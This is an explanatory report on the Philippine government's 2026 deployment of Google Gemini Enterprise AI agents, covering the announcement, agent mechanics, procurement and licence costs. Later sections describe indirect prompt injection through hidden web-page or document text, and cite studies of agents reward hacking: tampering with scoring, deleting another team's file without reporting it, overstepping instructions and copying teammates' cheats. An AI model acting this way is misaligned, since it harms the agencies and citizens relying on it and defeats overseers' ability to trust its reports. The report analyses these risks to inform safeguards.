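# The Philippine government's deployment of Google Gemini Enterprise AI agents

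## What did the Philippine government and Google announce in June 2026?

On 22 June 2026, Google Cloud and the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) announced a multi-year partnership to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the daily work of the Philippine government. DICT is the national ministry for digital policy, internet connectivity and cybersecurity. Google Cloud is the part of Google that sells computing power, data storage, security services and AI software to organisations. The press release (Google Cloud, 2026) covers AI tools for public servants and citizens, a shared cyber defence for government agencies, and the subsea cables and land networks that carry the country's data.

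The AI tools are mostly for using and building AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and uses tools, such as search or email, to carry out a task. A language model is a program that has learned to write text from large amounts of existing text, and Google's models are called Gemini. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can look through an office's records, produce a file and send it to someone.

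Google Cloud illustrated this with an economic analyst who asks for a running analysis of fertiliser prices, a list of supply problems and a brief with citations. The agents search hundreds of web sources, read the agency's own economic archives, chart the price trends and write a report with recommendations. They send messages to the people concerned only after the analyst has reviewed and revised the report. In a simpler example, a city building official types a request for last month's pending permit applications from one barangay, the smallest unit of Philippine local government, and gets back records from several databases. Both cases are hypothetical, and the press release names no agency that already works this way.

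### The three parts

The first part, which DICT and Google Cloud call "AI Agents for Public Sector", involves two Google products with similar names. The Gemini Enterprise app is a workplace chat interface where staff search their organisation's data and use or create AI agents. More than 50,000 public servants are to get it "as a start". Software developers use the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform to build, run and govern AI agents. DICT plans to use the platform for public-facing services that would let citizens ask, by speaking or typing in a local language, how to register a very small business, when a health centre is open or how to get disaster relief.

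The press release places these citizen agents in "e-government platforms" without naming any. GovInsider's *Philippines' DICT to integrate AI agents in the government's digital platforms* listed the government's mobile superapp and digital ID among the platforms. The superapp, eGovPH, is DICT's attempt to put government services into a single app.

The programme also includes Google Workspace, Google's email, documents and other office software. Connectors let the Gemini Enterprise app read and sometimes change data in Workspace and in rival products such as Microsoft 365. DICT's larger target is to "facilitate the use of" Gemini Enterprise and Workspace by more than 200,000 public servants over 18 months.

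With Google Cloud's support, DICT's Cybersecurity Bureau has formed a cyber defence alliance of government agencies. The alliance works through the National Security Operations Center (NSOC), where staff monitor security events from across the government. It uses Cybershield, Google Cloud's package of threat intelligence, monitoring software and expert help. Security teams from 56 agencies had joined and trained by the day of the announcement, and DICT wanted 90 agencies by the end of June, eight days later.

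The connectivity part of the announcement concerns two subsea cable systems, Apricot and the Taiwan-Philippines-U.S. (TPU) cable, and the Luzon Bypass Infrastructure, a DICT-managed land corridor for fibre-optic cable on the island of Luzon. Google Cloud said linking them could relieve bottlenecks in the domestic network and free DICT's resources for more public Wi-Fi in schools and hospitals. The press release also mentions equipment that sends data through the air by laser, but gives no site or date for it.

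### What existed, and what was still a plan

The announcement mixes completed work with plans, sometimes in the same paragraph, and the verbs are the best way to tell them apart. The table sorts the main statements by their status on 22 June 2026.

| Status | Subject | Wording in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Gemini Enterprise and Workspace on sale to agencies | "have made … available" |
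| Done | Cybershield at the NSOC | "has deployed" |
| Done | 56 agencies in the cyber alliance | "have been onboarded and trained" |
| Under way | Protection of the 2026 ASEAN summits in the Philippines | "is also being used to secure" |
| Under way | Measurement of use, savings and satisfaction | "continuing to track metrics" |
| Planned for the end of June 2026 | 90 agencies in the cyber alliance | "to be onboarded" |
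| Planned, no date | Gemini Enterprise app for more than 50,000 public servants | "will be equipped" |
| Planned, no date | AI agents for citizens | "plans to use" |
| Planned over 18 months | Gemini Enterprise and Workspace for more than 200,000 public servants | "plans to facilitate the use of" |
| Related | The TPU and Apricot cables | "complements" |
| Related | A link from the cables to the Luzon Bypass Infrastructure | "can be established" |

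The tools in the first row are available through the eMarketplace, an online store where the Procurement Service of the Department of Budget and Management (PS-DBM) offers approved goods and services to government agencies. Agencies can therefore order Gemini Enterprise, but their staff do not necessarily have it.

The 200,000 target has an eighteen-month deadline, which falls on 22 December 2027 if counted from 22 June 2026. By early December 2026, less than a third of that period had passed. The 50,000 target has no deadline and counts people who will get the Gemini Enterprise app. For the larger target, DICT will "facilitate" the use of Gemini Enterprise *and* Workspace by 200,000 people, but it is unclear from the press release whether each person must have both. Depending on how DICT counts, an employee who received only a Google email account might qualify. It is also unclear whether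 the total includes public servants who already used Workspace before June. DICT could therefore meet the larger target with far fewer than 200,000 people using AI agents.

Several press accounts missed these distinctions. Verdict reported that more than 50,000 public servants "currently" had access to the Gemini Enterprise app, although this was only planned. Computer Weekly's *Philippine government taps Google Cloud to deploy AI agents* described all 50,000 as frontline staff, meaning those who deal with the public. Google Cloud had written "knowledge and frontline workers", and the analyst with the fertiliser brief is clearly a knowledge worker. *DICT, Google to boost AI and cybersecurity in gov't services* (Pascual, 2026), in the *Philippine Daily Inquirer*'s online technology pages, presented both numbers as training targets. The press release mentions "upskilling programs" in a quotation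 from the DICT secretary, but gives no number for them.

News reports distorted the cable plans more than any other part of the announcement. Computer Weekly reported that the partnership "brings major upgrades" to the country's subsea infrastructure, and *DICT, Google Cloud ink multi-year AI, cybersecurity deal* (Medilo, 2026) likewise listed infrastructure upgrades as one of the deal's three parts. According to the press release, however, Google and its partners in Pacific Connect, a cable-building initiative, are extending the TPU cable, and the partnership with DICT only "complements" that work. The cable plans also predate the partnership. Google Cloud said in 2024 that it would extend TPU to the Northern Mariana Islands, according to TNGlobal. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the cables depend on the sale of AI tools to Philippine agencies, or that DICT is paying for them.

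Some errors made the partnership look more advanced than it was, but GovInsider understated its progress by writing that DICT "would establish" the cyber alliance, which already included 56 agencies.

### How the partnership grew

DICT and Google Cloud called the collaboration "expanded", and Google already had Philippine government customers before 2026. When Google Cloud appointed Jennifer Ligones as its country manager in 2025, TNGlobal listed the departments of education, health, and environment and natural resources among the organisations that used its services, alongside telecoms companies, a digital bank and a chain of shopping malls. The article does not specify what the three departments bought. The company described Ligones's job as leading "go-to-market strategy and operations", meaning sales. She is also the Google executive quoted in the June press release, which gives no evidence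 for her claim that public servants will solve complex problems "in minutes rather than months".

TNGlobal reported that Google's software and licences, including Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and a security product, went on the eMarketplace in March 2026. Twelve days before the June announcement, a cloud services provider ran a sponsored article on Philstar.com, *MaroonStudios signs agreement with PS-DBM, enabling addition of Google Cloud Platform* (2026), publicising an agreement to add Google's general computing services to the same store.

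Much of what DICT and Google presented on 22 June was therefore already in place. Agencies had been able to order the AI tools for about three months, dozens of agencies had joined the cyber alliance, and Google had been planning its cables for years. The two user targets and DICT's plan to build citizen services on Google's agent platform were newer, and they have produced the fewest results so far.

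DICT and Google Cloud said they wanted to make government services "simpler, faster, and more secure for every Filipino". Henry Aguda, then the DICT secretary, spoke of removing "bureaucratic friction" and used the phrase "Digital Bayanihan", after the Filipino tradition of neighbours helping one another with a shared task.

The two parties wrote that the partnership "advances" the Philippine Development Plan 2023–2028, the national government's plan for economic and social development, and would help the country become a digital economy that is productive, resilient against cyberattacks and inclusive. They did not cite a chapter, a target or a budget line. Almost any large purchase of government software could be linked to the plan this loosely, so the statement is weak evidence that the plan calls for this one. The deadline for the 200,000 users comes about a year before the plan period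 ends. For the cables, the press release refers to a separate document, DICT's National Digital Connectivity Plan.

### What the parties left out

TNGlobal noted that DICT and Google Cloud's announcement gave no commercial terms, no detailed account of what each agency would buy, and no timetable for the first AI services open to the public. DICT and Google Cloud also did not say which platforms or agencies would go first.

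The press release also does not give the contract value, the number of paid licences or the number of years meant by "multi-year". It does not name the 56 agencies in the cyber alliance, the employers of the first 50,000 users or the "local languages" that the citizen agents will handle. DICT promised to measure frequency of use, productivity gains, cost savings and user satisfaction, but it published no starting values, set no threshold for success and did not commit to releasing the results. The word "continuing" implies that DICT already had some of these measurements in June.

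There may not be a single contract. Medilo and Pascual called the arrangement a "deal" and Verdict called it an "agreement", while DICT and Google Cloud used only the word "collaboration". If each agency orders its own licences through the eMarketplace, which would be an ordinary way to buy software, the cost may be spread across many budgets and there may be no overall price to disclose. The 200,000 target would then depend on decisions by agencies that DICT does not run, which may be why DICT promised only to "facilitate" use.

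Neither DICT nor Google Cloud appears to have filled in these details by early December 2026. Murcia (2026), in *Aguda resignation accepted; possible DICT successors emerge*, reported on 10 October that the presidential palace had accepted Aguda's resignation as head of DICT. The resignation followed public criticism of DICT's temporary block on the chat platform Discord, and came while the Ombudsman, who prosecutes official misconduct, was investigating alleged irregularities in the government's free Wi-Fi programme. The June announcement had said better cables would help expand free Wi-Fi, but Murcia did not connect either the Discord block or the Wi-Fi investigation to Google.

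President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. appointed Robert Joseph de Claro as DICT secretary on 13 October. According to *Who is DICT's new chief Robert de Claro?* (Estrada, 2026), he has a degree in computer science and came from the Social Security System, the state pension fund for private-sector workers, where he chaired the information technology committee and oversaw work on digital services for members. That background might make him sympathetic to the plan for citizen services, but the pledges that *New DICT chief vows to lower Internet costs, streamline licensing* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) highlighted when he took office on 19 October were cheaper internet access, better telecommunications and faster licensing of internet providers. It is unclear whether he will hold DICT to Aguda's user targets.

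## How does Gemini Enterprise work, and how can its agents fail?

Most of the public servants in DICT's plans would use the Gemini Enterprise app, which requires no programming. Only developers would use the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The app runs on the platform, so the platform's security and oversight features also cover the app, according to Google Cloud.

Gemini Enterprise went on sale in the Philippines in October 2025 and included the chat functions of Agentspace, Google's previous assistant for employees, according to InsiderPH's *Gemini Enterprise brings agentic AI to Philippine workplaces* (2025). In April 2026, Google renamed its developer platform, Vertex AI, to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026).

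The app comes with ready-made agents, such as Deep Research, which gathers and combines information from many sources. Staff can also make their own agents without writing code. Since April, they have been able to choose agents from other companies, such as Accenture, Adobe and Oracle, according to Google Cloud's announcement (Thomas, 2026). Developers can use more than 200 models on the platform, including Claude, from Google's competitor Anthropic.

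If anyone in an office can make an agent, the office may soon have dozens, including some whose creators have changed jobs. Google Cloud explained that each agent on the platform has an identity that administrators can trace, and that developers can test agents in simulations and read a full record of the steps they took. *Gemini for Government* (Moon, 2026), which covers Google's offer to the United States public sector, also describes a registry of active agents and the data sources they use. DICT and Google Cloud did not specify which of these controls Philippine agencies have bought or switched on.

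### What changed in October 2026

The main change to the app since June is the "Gemini agent", which Google Cloud introduced on 8 October. It works inside the Gemini Enterprise app, Workspace and other companies' services, according to *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as 'universal agent for work'* (Li, 2026). Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said users give it "objectives, not instructions."

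Dotson (2026) describes the Gemini agent in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*. The agent keeps one memory of what a user has told it across phones, laptops and chat programs. It can create smaller agents that have their own email addresses and file storage but can access only the context that the user or the user's team provides. Staff can save a procedure as a reusable "skill" and share it with colleagues. The software also chooses a model to suit each task. It might send a simple task to Gemini Flash, a small and fast model, and a long one to Argon, a flagship model from the Gemini 4 family.

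Philippine agencies may not have any of this. Sood (2026) reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that the Gemini agent was in private preview for enterprise customers. An agency that ordered the app through the eMarketplace would therefore not automatically get it. The industry packages Kurian (2026) listed in *Gemini at Work 2026* were for financial services and legal teams. If the Gemini agent reaches Philippine offices, people will supervise the software less closely, because the October product is for people who hand over a job and come back when it is finished, whereas the typical user in June asked a question and read the answer.

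### A permit search, step by step

In Google Cloud's example, a building official asks for the past month's pending permit applications in Barangay Central. This is closer to the older way of working. The company described only the request and the result, but a workplace search tool built around a language model would usually take the following steps in between.

The official signs in with a work account, which identifies the official and the groups they belong to. Every later check depends on that information. If a clerk on the building staff moved to the treasurer's office in March and nobody updated the account, the app will still treat the clerk as building staff in June.

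Next, the model turns the sentence into a plan. It has to work out the place, the type of document, the status and the dates, and it can get any of them wrong. Someone who asks on 22 June for applications from "the past month" may mean the last 30 days, which began on 23 May, or the calendar month of May, and the two periods share only nine days. "Pending" may or may not include applications with unpaid fees. A well-designed agent asks which meaning the official intends, or at least states the one it has chosen.

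The agent then needs connectors to the systems that hold the records. Dotson's list of systems the Gemini agent can reach includes Microsoft Office, Slack, Salesforce and databases such as the widely used Postgres, but no Philippine permit system. A city whose permit software stores its data in Postgres may be able to connect it fairly easily, while another city may have to pay a developer to build a connector.

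Connectors of this kind generally work in one of two ways. Some copy records into a search index in advance, which makes searching fast, but a permit approved this morning may still show up as pending. Others query the original system when a request arrives, so their results are current but limited to what that system's own search can find.

Before the app shows anything, it should check which records the official has the right to open. An index can store each file's access list with its text and leave out any file the user could not open directly. If a list is wrong, the check will be wrong too. The check may also fail if the connector logs in to the permit database through one shared account with wide access, because the database then applies that account's permissions to every request, whichever official made it.

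Next, the agent has to retrieve the permit applications. Search engines rank documents by how well they match a query and return the best matches. That suits someone who needs one good answer, but the building official asked for *all* the applications. If there are 40 and the search returns the best 20, the official's list is missing half of them. A database query avoids this problem because it applies exact conditions to every row. A well-built permit agent would therefore use a database query to find the applications and ranked search only for letters, plans and other free text.

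The model then writes its answer from the retrieved records and cites them, which is called grounding. The official can open a cited source and compare it with the answer. Finally, if the official wants the agent to write to applicants or change a status, a person should see and approve the exact message or change before it goes through. Google Cloud did not mention an approval step for the permit search, writing only that the official could "retrieve, synthesize, and act on" the information.

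For this to work, the records must be digital, a connector must reach them, and their access settings must be right. Suppose the barangay has 40 pending applications, of which 30 are in the database, six are scans that the software cannot read as text, and four are in a paper folder. The app can list only the 30 in the database, so its answer will leave out a quarter of the applications even though every citation is correct.

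Google Cloud wrote that the app would draw on "previously siloed data sources". In a Philippine city, these might be the permit office's database, the treasurer's payment records and the fire bureau's clearances. If each office gives the same application a different reference number, the agent has to match cases by name and address, and it may count one building twice or merge two applicants with the same surname. An agency with shared reference numbers and clean records would get much more from the app, though it would also have had less trouble finding its permits without it.

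### The fertiliser brief

Google Cloud's other example, the economic analyst's brief on fertiliser prices, is a much more demanding task for the software. The building official makes one request about records the city holds and can check the answer against the permit database. The analyst's agents read web pages written by people outside the government, and because their job is to "continuously analyze" prices, they keep running when the analyst is not watching.

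Google Cloud called the web pages "verified" but did not explain who verifies them or how. An agency could give the agents a fixed list of trusted sites, which would be safer but would stop them from reading the small trade publications where news of a shortage may first appear. Bad results are also hard for the analyst to notice. An official who knows Barangay Central may spot that a large new apartment block is missing from the list, but hardly anyone could tell from a finished chart that one of several hundred prices was in dollars instead of pesos.

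The analyst reviews the report before any messages go out, but Google Cloud did not say whether the analyst approves each message. An analyst could approve an accurate report without seeing that the agents were about to send it to the wrong mailing list.

### How small errors add up

An AI agent works through a chain of steps, so it can fail often even if each step rarely does. Suppose a job has five steps, each of which is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance that all five steps succeed is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

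| Each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% of the time | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% of the time | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

These percentages are calculated and do not come from tests of Gemini Enterprise. The permit search is near the left of the table. The fertiliser brief uses hundreds of web pages, which puts it beyond the right edge, although an error on one page may have little effect on an average price.

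Errors are rarely independent in practice, but this has a limited effect on the chance of a run with no errors. If five steps each fail 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is between 2%, if all the steps fail on the same occasions, and 10%, if no two ever fail together. The chance of a clean run is therefore between 90% and 98%, and assuming independence gives a figure close to the bottom of that range. If a wrong reading of "past month" spoils every later step, the result is worse, but clean runs are no rarer, because that run already contained an error.

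A failure rate of one in ten may be acceptable for a first draft, but at the scale of DICT's plans it would produce a lot of faulty work. If 50,000 people each made one five-step request per working day, about 4,800 answers a day would contain at least one error. Agents can do better than the table suggests when they check their own work. For example, if a database rejects a badly formed query, the agent can correct it and try again. But a missing record triggers no error message, so the agent may not notice it.

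### Missed records and invented content

Citations are the main protection against invented content. A language model can produce a permit number that looks right but does not exist, and an official who checks the cited source will discover the error. Citations are weaker against a subtler error, in which the source is real but does not support the sentence. They do not reveal relevant records that the agent failed to find.

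To check whether an agent is missing records, an office can count one month's applications by hand, ask the agent for the same count and compare the two. The platform's simulation and evaluation tools would let developers repeat this test after every change to a model or connector. A test covers only the questions its designers thought of, so Google Cloud's claim that these tools "guarantee quality" is too strong.

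DICT may not be collecting the data needed to tell whether this is a problem. The measurements it promised in June include user satisfaction but no error rate. An official who receives only 30 of 40 applications in a few seconds may still be very satisfied. The agents DICT plans for citizens would be riskier, because no official would read their answers before the public did.

### Files that staff should not see

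A search tool can follow every access setting and still reveal secrets. Suppose someone in a department shared a payroll spreadsheet with the whole organisation by mistake. The mistake does no harm for years because nobody knows the file exists. Then the department connects its shared drive to the app, and an employee asks what the directors earn. The app can find the spreadsheet and quote it because the employee always had permission to open it.

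The safeguard is tedious because an agency has to find the files that too many people can open and correct their access settings before connecting a system. It can also start with a few well-kept collections and add others later. The October design, in which smaller agents get only the context that a user or team provides, would limit what a single agent can reveal, but it would not correct the settings on files that people can search themselves.

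Google also offers a filter called Model Armor, which Moon recommended as protection against prompt injection, harmful content and leaks of sensitive data. Software can recognise text that looks like a tax number or a medical record, but a filter that looks only at the text cannot determine whether a particular employee may read it, because that depends on the employee's job. Moon called the protections "comprehensive" but gave no figures for how often they work. The June announcement does not mention Model Armor.

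### Prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document, web page or support ticket, and an AI agent that reads it follows them. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) calls this attack "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is which, and training makes models more likely to treat the parts differently, but neither measure is guaranteed to work.

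The fertiliser agents are an obvious target, since anyone can publish a web page. A trader who wants to move the market could add instructions in white text on a white background, telling AI agents to report a coming shortage. The permit search is less exposed, but applicants write many of the documents in a permit file, and one of them could upload a building plan with a hidden instruction to describe the application as complete.

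The damage an attack can do depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that reads outside text can leak private files only if it can also open those files and send messages. The fertiliser agents can do all three, since they read the web, open internal archives and message people. An agency could split the job between one agent that browses the web and passes on only prices and dates, a second agent that works with the archives, and a person who sends the messages. False prices could still get through, but a hidden instruction to email the archives to a stranger would probably fail.

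Google's newest models seem to resist these attacks better than most. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they were among the strongest in tests of indirect prompt injection by Gray Swan, an AI security company. But PromptArmor, another AI security company, reported successful attacks on models from every leading developer. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark attacks agents that do long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The models breached included Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor said no other known benchmark had breached. The company benefits from alarming results, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. An attacker with a website can also keep trying at almost no cost.

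### Agents that cheat

Besides making mistakes and being attacked, agents sometimes cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. They take a shortcut that makes a task look finished without doing it properly. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened on 1 December 2026, measures how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal reported that the scenarios spanned 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still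 using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal reported rates of 8.0% to 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest in the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models may mean little. The gap between Neon and Flash is far too big to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

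Gray Swan tested models, not the Gemini Enterprise app with its connectors, access checks and filters. DICT and Google Cloud named no model in June, so nobody outside the partnership can tell which of the scores, if any, applies to a Philippine office. Google was promoting Gemini 3.5 to governments at the time, as Moon's article shows, and several newer models have come out since. Agents from other companies may run on still other models. The score for Gemini 3.8 Flash is still a reason to ask which models the agents use, because Google's October software might send simple tasks to a Flash model. To know its risk, an agency would need the name and version of every model its agents use, and would need to be told when Google changes one.

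The scenarios also gave agents something to tamper with, while a plain permit search offers few opportunities for tampering. The risk of tampering would be greater if an office told an agent to clear its backlog and judged it by the number of open cases, because the quickest way to lower that number is to close cases without dealing with them.

Removing opportunities to cheat seems to work well. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed loopholes in the agents' working environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without making the agents worse at their tasks. A permit office might do this by letting an agent read an application's status but not change it. In the same research, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones, so a good score in short tests may be a poor guide to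 how an agent will behave on a job like the fertiliser brief.

That job has another weakness: its agents work as a group and can copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by others. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

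Vaid's agents worked on tasks with automatic checks, and a fertiliser brief has no such check unless the agency adds one. The experiments are still relevant to how an agency sets up shared work, since Gemini Enterprise has shared workspaces for teams and agents, which Google Cloud announced as Projects. If a reviewer finds that an agent has made up a price, deleting its work from the shared space would be safer than leaving it there with a warning.

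In daily use, agents may also cheat less often than they do more than they were asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted the complaints into categories that could overlap, with 43.4% under "overeagerness", 17.2% under destructive actions and only 6.0% under reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and many come from websites popular with programmers, so they cannot show how often agents misbehave in a government office. They do suggest watching for agents that exceed their instructions. For example, if an official asked only for a list of applicants and the agent also sent each of them a reminder, the city would have to apologise even though the agent hadn't cheated.

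### Approval without reading

Human approval is the last safeguard against all of these failures, and it works only if people read what they approve. This becomes harder to sustain as the software improves, because an official who has found nothing wrong in 50 lists has little reason to check the next one carefully. A long report with a hundred citations is a bigger problem, since checking it properly could take most of the time the agent saved.

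In the five-step example, about 9.6% of answers contain an error. A reviewer who catches four out of five of these answers reduces that share to about 1.9%. The share stays at 9.6% if the reviewer clicks "approve" without looking, but the agency's records will show in both cases that a person signed off.

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by putting a few known errors into the agents' output and counting how many come back corrected. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not which errors are planted. The agency can also save people's attention for the decisions that matter by requiring approval for a message to 200 applicants, for example, but not for a list of permits that an official will only read. The approval screen should show the message's recipients and attachments along with its text.

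Using a second AI system as the reviewer would be cheaper, but Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated anyway after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. An AI reviewer may still be useful for repetitive checks, such as whether every price in the fertiliser brief matches its source. Someone at the agency would then have to decide what to do with the work that fails, and keep the other agents from copying it.

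## How do agencies buy it, what does it cost, and how easily could they leave?

Agencies buy licences for the Gemini Enterprise app from PS-DBM, a government body, rather than from Google. A private reseller, Maroon Studios, supplies the licences. The New Government Procurement Act (Congress of the Philippines, *Republic Act No. 12009*, 2024) sets the rules for these purchases.

Section 20 of the Act requires agencies to buy common-use supplies and equipment, meaning things they use repeatedly in their daily work, through the government's electronic procurement system, PhilGEPS, which includes the eMarketplace. Section 40 requires them to buy these items from PS-DBM as long as it has them. Much of the category is ordinary office stock. For example, UP Cebu (2026), a campus of the state university, plans to buy 505 reams of multipurpose A4 paper from PS-DBM in 2027. The category also includes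 software, so the same rules apply to licences for AI agents.

A product must first meet some conditions set out in *Resolution No. 10-2025* (2025) of the Government Procurement Policy Board (GPPB), which sets the detailed purchasing rules. Agencies must use the product frequently, and PS-DBM must publish it in a list of common-use items and post its full technical specifications. Email software clearly meets the first condition. AI agents meet it less clearly, because few Philippine offices can have used them daily by early 2026. PS-DBM seems to apply the test to software as a whole.

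### When the store opened

Google Cloud wrote in the June press release that the eMarketplace launched in the first quarter of 2026. Philippine government records show that it launched more than a year earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | GPPB adds software to the common-use list, but agencies have to order it manually |
| October 2024 | GPPB approves rules for a pilot of the eMarketplace |
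| 13 December 2024 | PS-DBM launches the eMarketplace, at first for motor vehicles |
| April 2025 | The pilot ends |
| 25 September 2025 | GPPB approves updated rules |
| December 2025 | Software goes on sale in the store, starting with Google's |
| 10 March 2026 | PS-DBM and Google hold a launch event for Google's software |
| 25 May 2026 | PS-DBM and Maroon Studios sign an agreement on Google's cloud computing services |
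| June 2026 | Those cloud computing services go on sale |

Google Cloud may have confused the store's launch with its own launch event in March 2026. Software went on sale later than planned. PS-DBM (2024) had listed software, cloud computing, cars and airline tickets as pilot products, but the first two were not on sale when the pilot ended. Agencies may have been able to order some Google software from December 2025. PS-DBM (2026) did not specify in its account of the March event whether Gemini Enterprise was among the December products.

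Google Cloud also wrote that the eMarketplace is "built on" Google's infrastructure. PS-DBM did not mention a hosting company in its accounts of the March event or the 2024 launch. Google Cloud's sentence also contains a wrong date, which is a reason to confirm the hosting claim.

If the statement is true, Google hosts the store where it competes for government customers, and rival cloud companies would have to sell their services there too. Hosting the store would not in itself let Google see rivals' offers or change their ranking. Section 22 of the Act also allows the Commission on Audit, the government's auditor, to check the system's security and integrity at any time. But hosting the store would make PS-DBM a Google customer as well as the agency that negotiates Google's prices, and PS-DBM might bargain less hard with a company it would find difficult to replace.

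### An order, step by step

Suppose a city wants 100 licences for the building officials who search for permits. GPPB's *Circular No. 03-2025* (2025) sets out the procedure.

The city first lists the licences in its yearly plan for common-use supplies. It marks the purchase as "agency to agency", meaning that it is buying from another part of government and doesn't have to hold a tender. Plans for 2027 were due by 31 August 2026, according to the form UP Cebu filled in. That was ten weeks after DICT and Google Cloud announced the partnership. A city that left out Gemini Enterprise can file a supplementary plan, but PS-DBM will not supply more than the plans contain. PS-DBM could therefore use the plans to estimate how many licences agencies intend to buy in 2027, when most of DICT's eighteen months fall.

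Next, the mayor or a representative appoints a coordinator to manage the city's accounts and a buyer to place orders. These should be two different people if the city has enough staff. The buyer compares the products in the store, uploads the documents and pays from an electronic wallet or with a government purchase card. PS-DBM has three calendar days to check the documents and approve the order. Once the merchant delivers, the city has another three days to inspect and test what it bought. PS-DBM pays the merchant after the city accepts the goods.

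Three days is enough time to find out whether a laptop starts or whether 100 officials can sign in to the app, but probably not to discover that the app misses a quarter of the pending permits, especially if nobody has built the connector yet. The city can ask for a replacement if a product does not meet its technical specifications, but missing permits would help its case only if PS-DBM's specifications covered the completeness of search results. The penalty for late delivery, 0.1% of the price per day, does not cover wrong answers. A cautious city would put all 100 licences in its plan, order ten, test them for a month and then decide about the other 90.

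### The reseller

Maroon Studios is the "primary fulfiller" of Google Cloud products in the Philippines, according to PS-DBM (2026). To sell in the eMarketplace, a company must show that it has completed a relevant contract and swear to supply the goods on time at the posted price. The Google products sold there also include tools for the Chrome browser, according to *MaroonStudios signs agreement with PS-DBM, enabling addition of Google Cloud Platform*.

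The Act allows PS-DBM to sell goods on consignment, passing agencies' payments to the merchant, minus any fee, without first buying the goods itself. If PS-DBM sells Google's licences this way, nobody in government had to commit to a total quantity. That would be another possible reason why DICT and Google Cloud gave no contract value.

### What a licence costs

PS-DBM lists its software prices separately for buyers. Its public announcements don't include the price of Gemini Enterprise or the number of orders. In an advisory on new prices, PS-DBM (2026) said only that it had negotiated larger discounts with the merchant and that they increase with order size.

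Google's prices for the British public sector give a rough idea of the possible cost. Google Cloud (2026) listed US dollar prices for five editions in January. The table multiplies those prices by DICT's two user targets, before any tax, mark-up or discount. "FL" probably stands for frontline.

| Edition | Per user per month | 50,000 users for a year | 200,000 users for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
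| Enterprise FL Starter | $7 | $4.2 million | $16.8 million |
| Enterprise FL | $15 | $9 million | $36 million |
| Business | $25 | $15 million | $60 million |
| Enterprise Standard | $35 | $21 million | $84 million |
| Enterprise Plus | $60 | $36 million | $144 million |

These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of the Philippine bill. For 200,000 users, each dollar of the monthly price per user adds $2.4 million a year, so discounting the Standard edition to $30 would reduce its yearly cost to $72 million. The mix of editions affects the total more. If half of the first 50,000 users had Standard licences and half had FL Starter, the year would cost $12.6 million instead of $21 million. DICT's larger target also counts users of Workspace, whose cheapest business edition costs $7 a month on a yearly plan, according to Google.

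An agency can pay well above the maker's list price. PS-DBM's *Enterprise Agreement (Volume License) Price List for November 2021* (2021) gives a list price of $1,760 for one Microsoft supply-chain product. The reseller added 0.5%, value-added tax added 12%, and PS-DBM added 4% to the price it paid, so the agency paid about 17% more than the list price. With the same additions, a $35 Gemini licence would cost about $41. PS-DBM may have different terms with Maroon Studios, and the volume discounts would offset at least part of any increase.

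Training costs extra. A standard session is £7,000 on the British price list. At that price, training the first 50,000 users in groups of 25 would cost £14 million. DICT would presumably use online courses instead, or train a smaller group to teach the rest. DICT and Google Cloud did not say who would pay for the training they promised in June.

### Charges that depend on use

A licence may not cover everything an agent does. AI companies usually charge developers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent can use a great many tokens while running unattended.

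If the fertiliser agents in Google Cloud's example read 300 web pages a day at 3,000 tokens a page, they would use 27 million tokens in a 30-day month. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, that would cost $54, more than a Standard licence for the analyst who started them. The real amount would depend on the model and on how often the agents reread the same pages. The agents that DICT plans for citizens would have no fixed number of licensed users, so their cost would rise with every question from the public.

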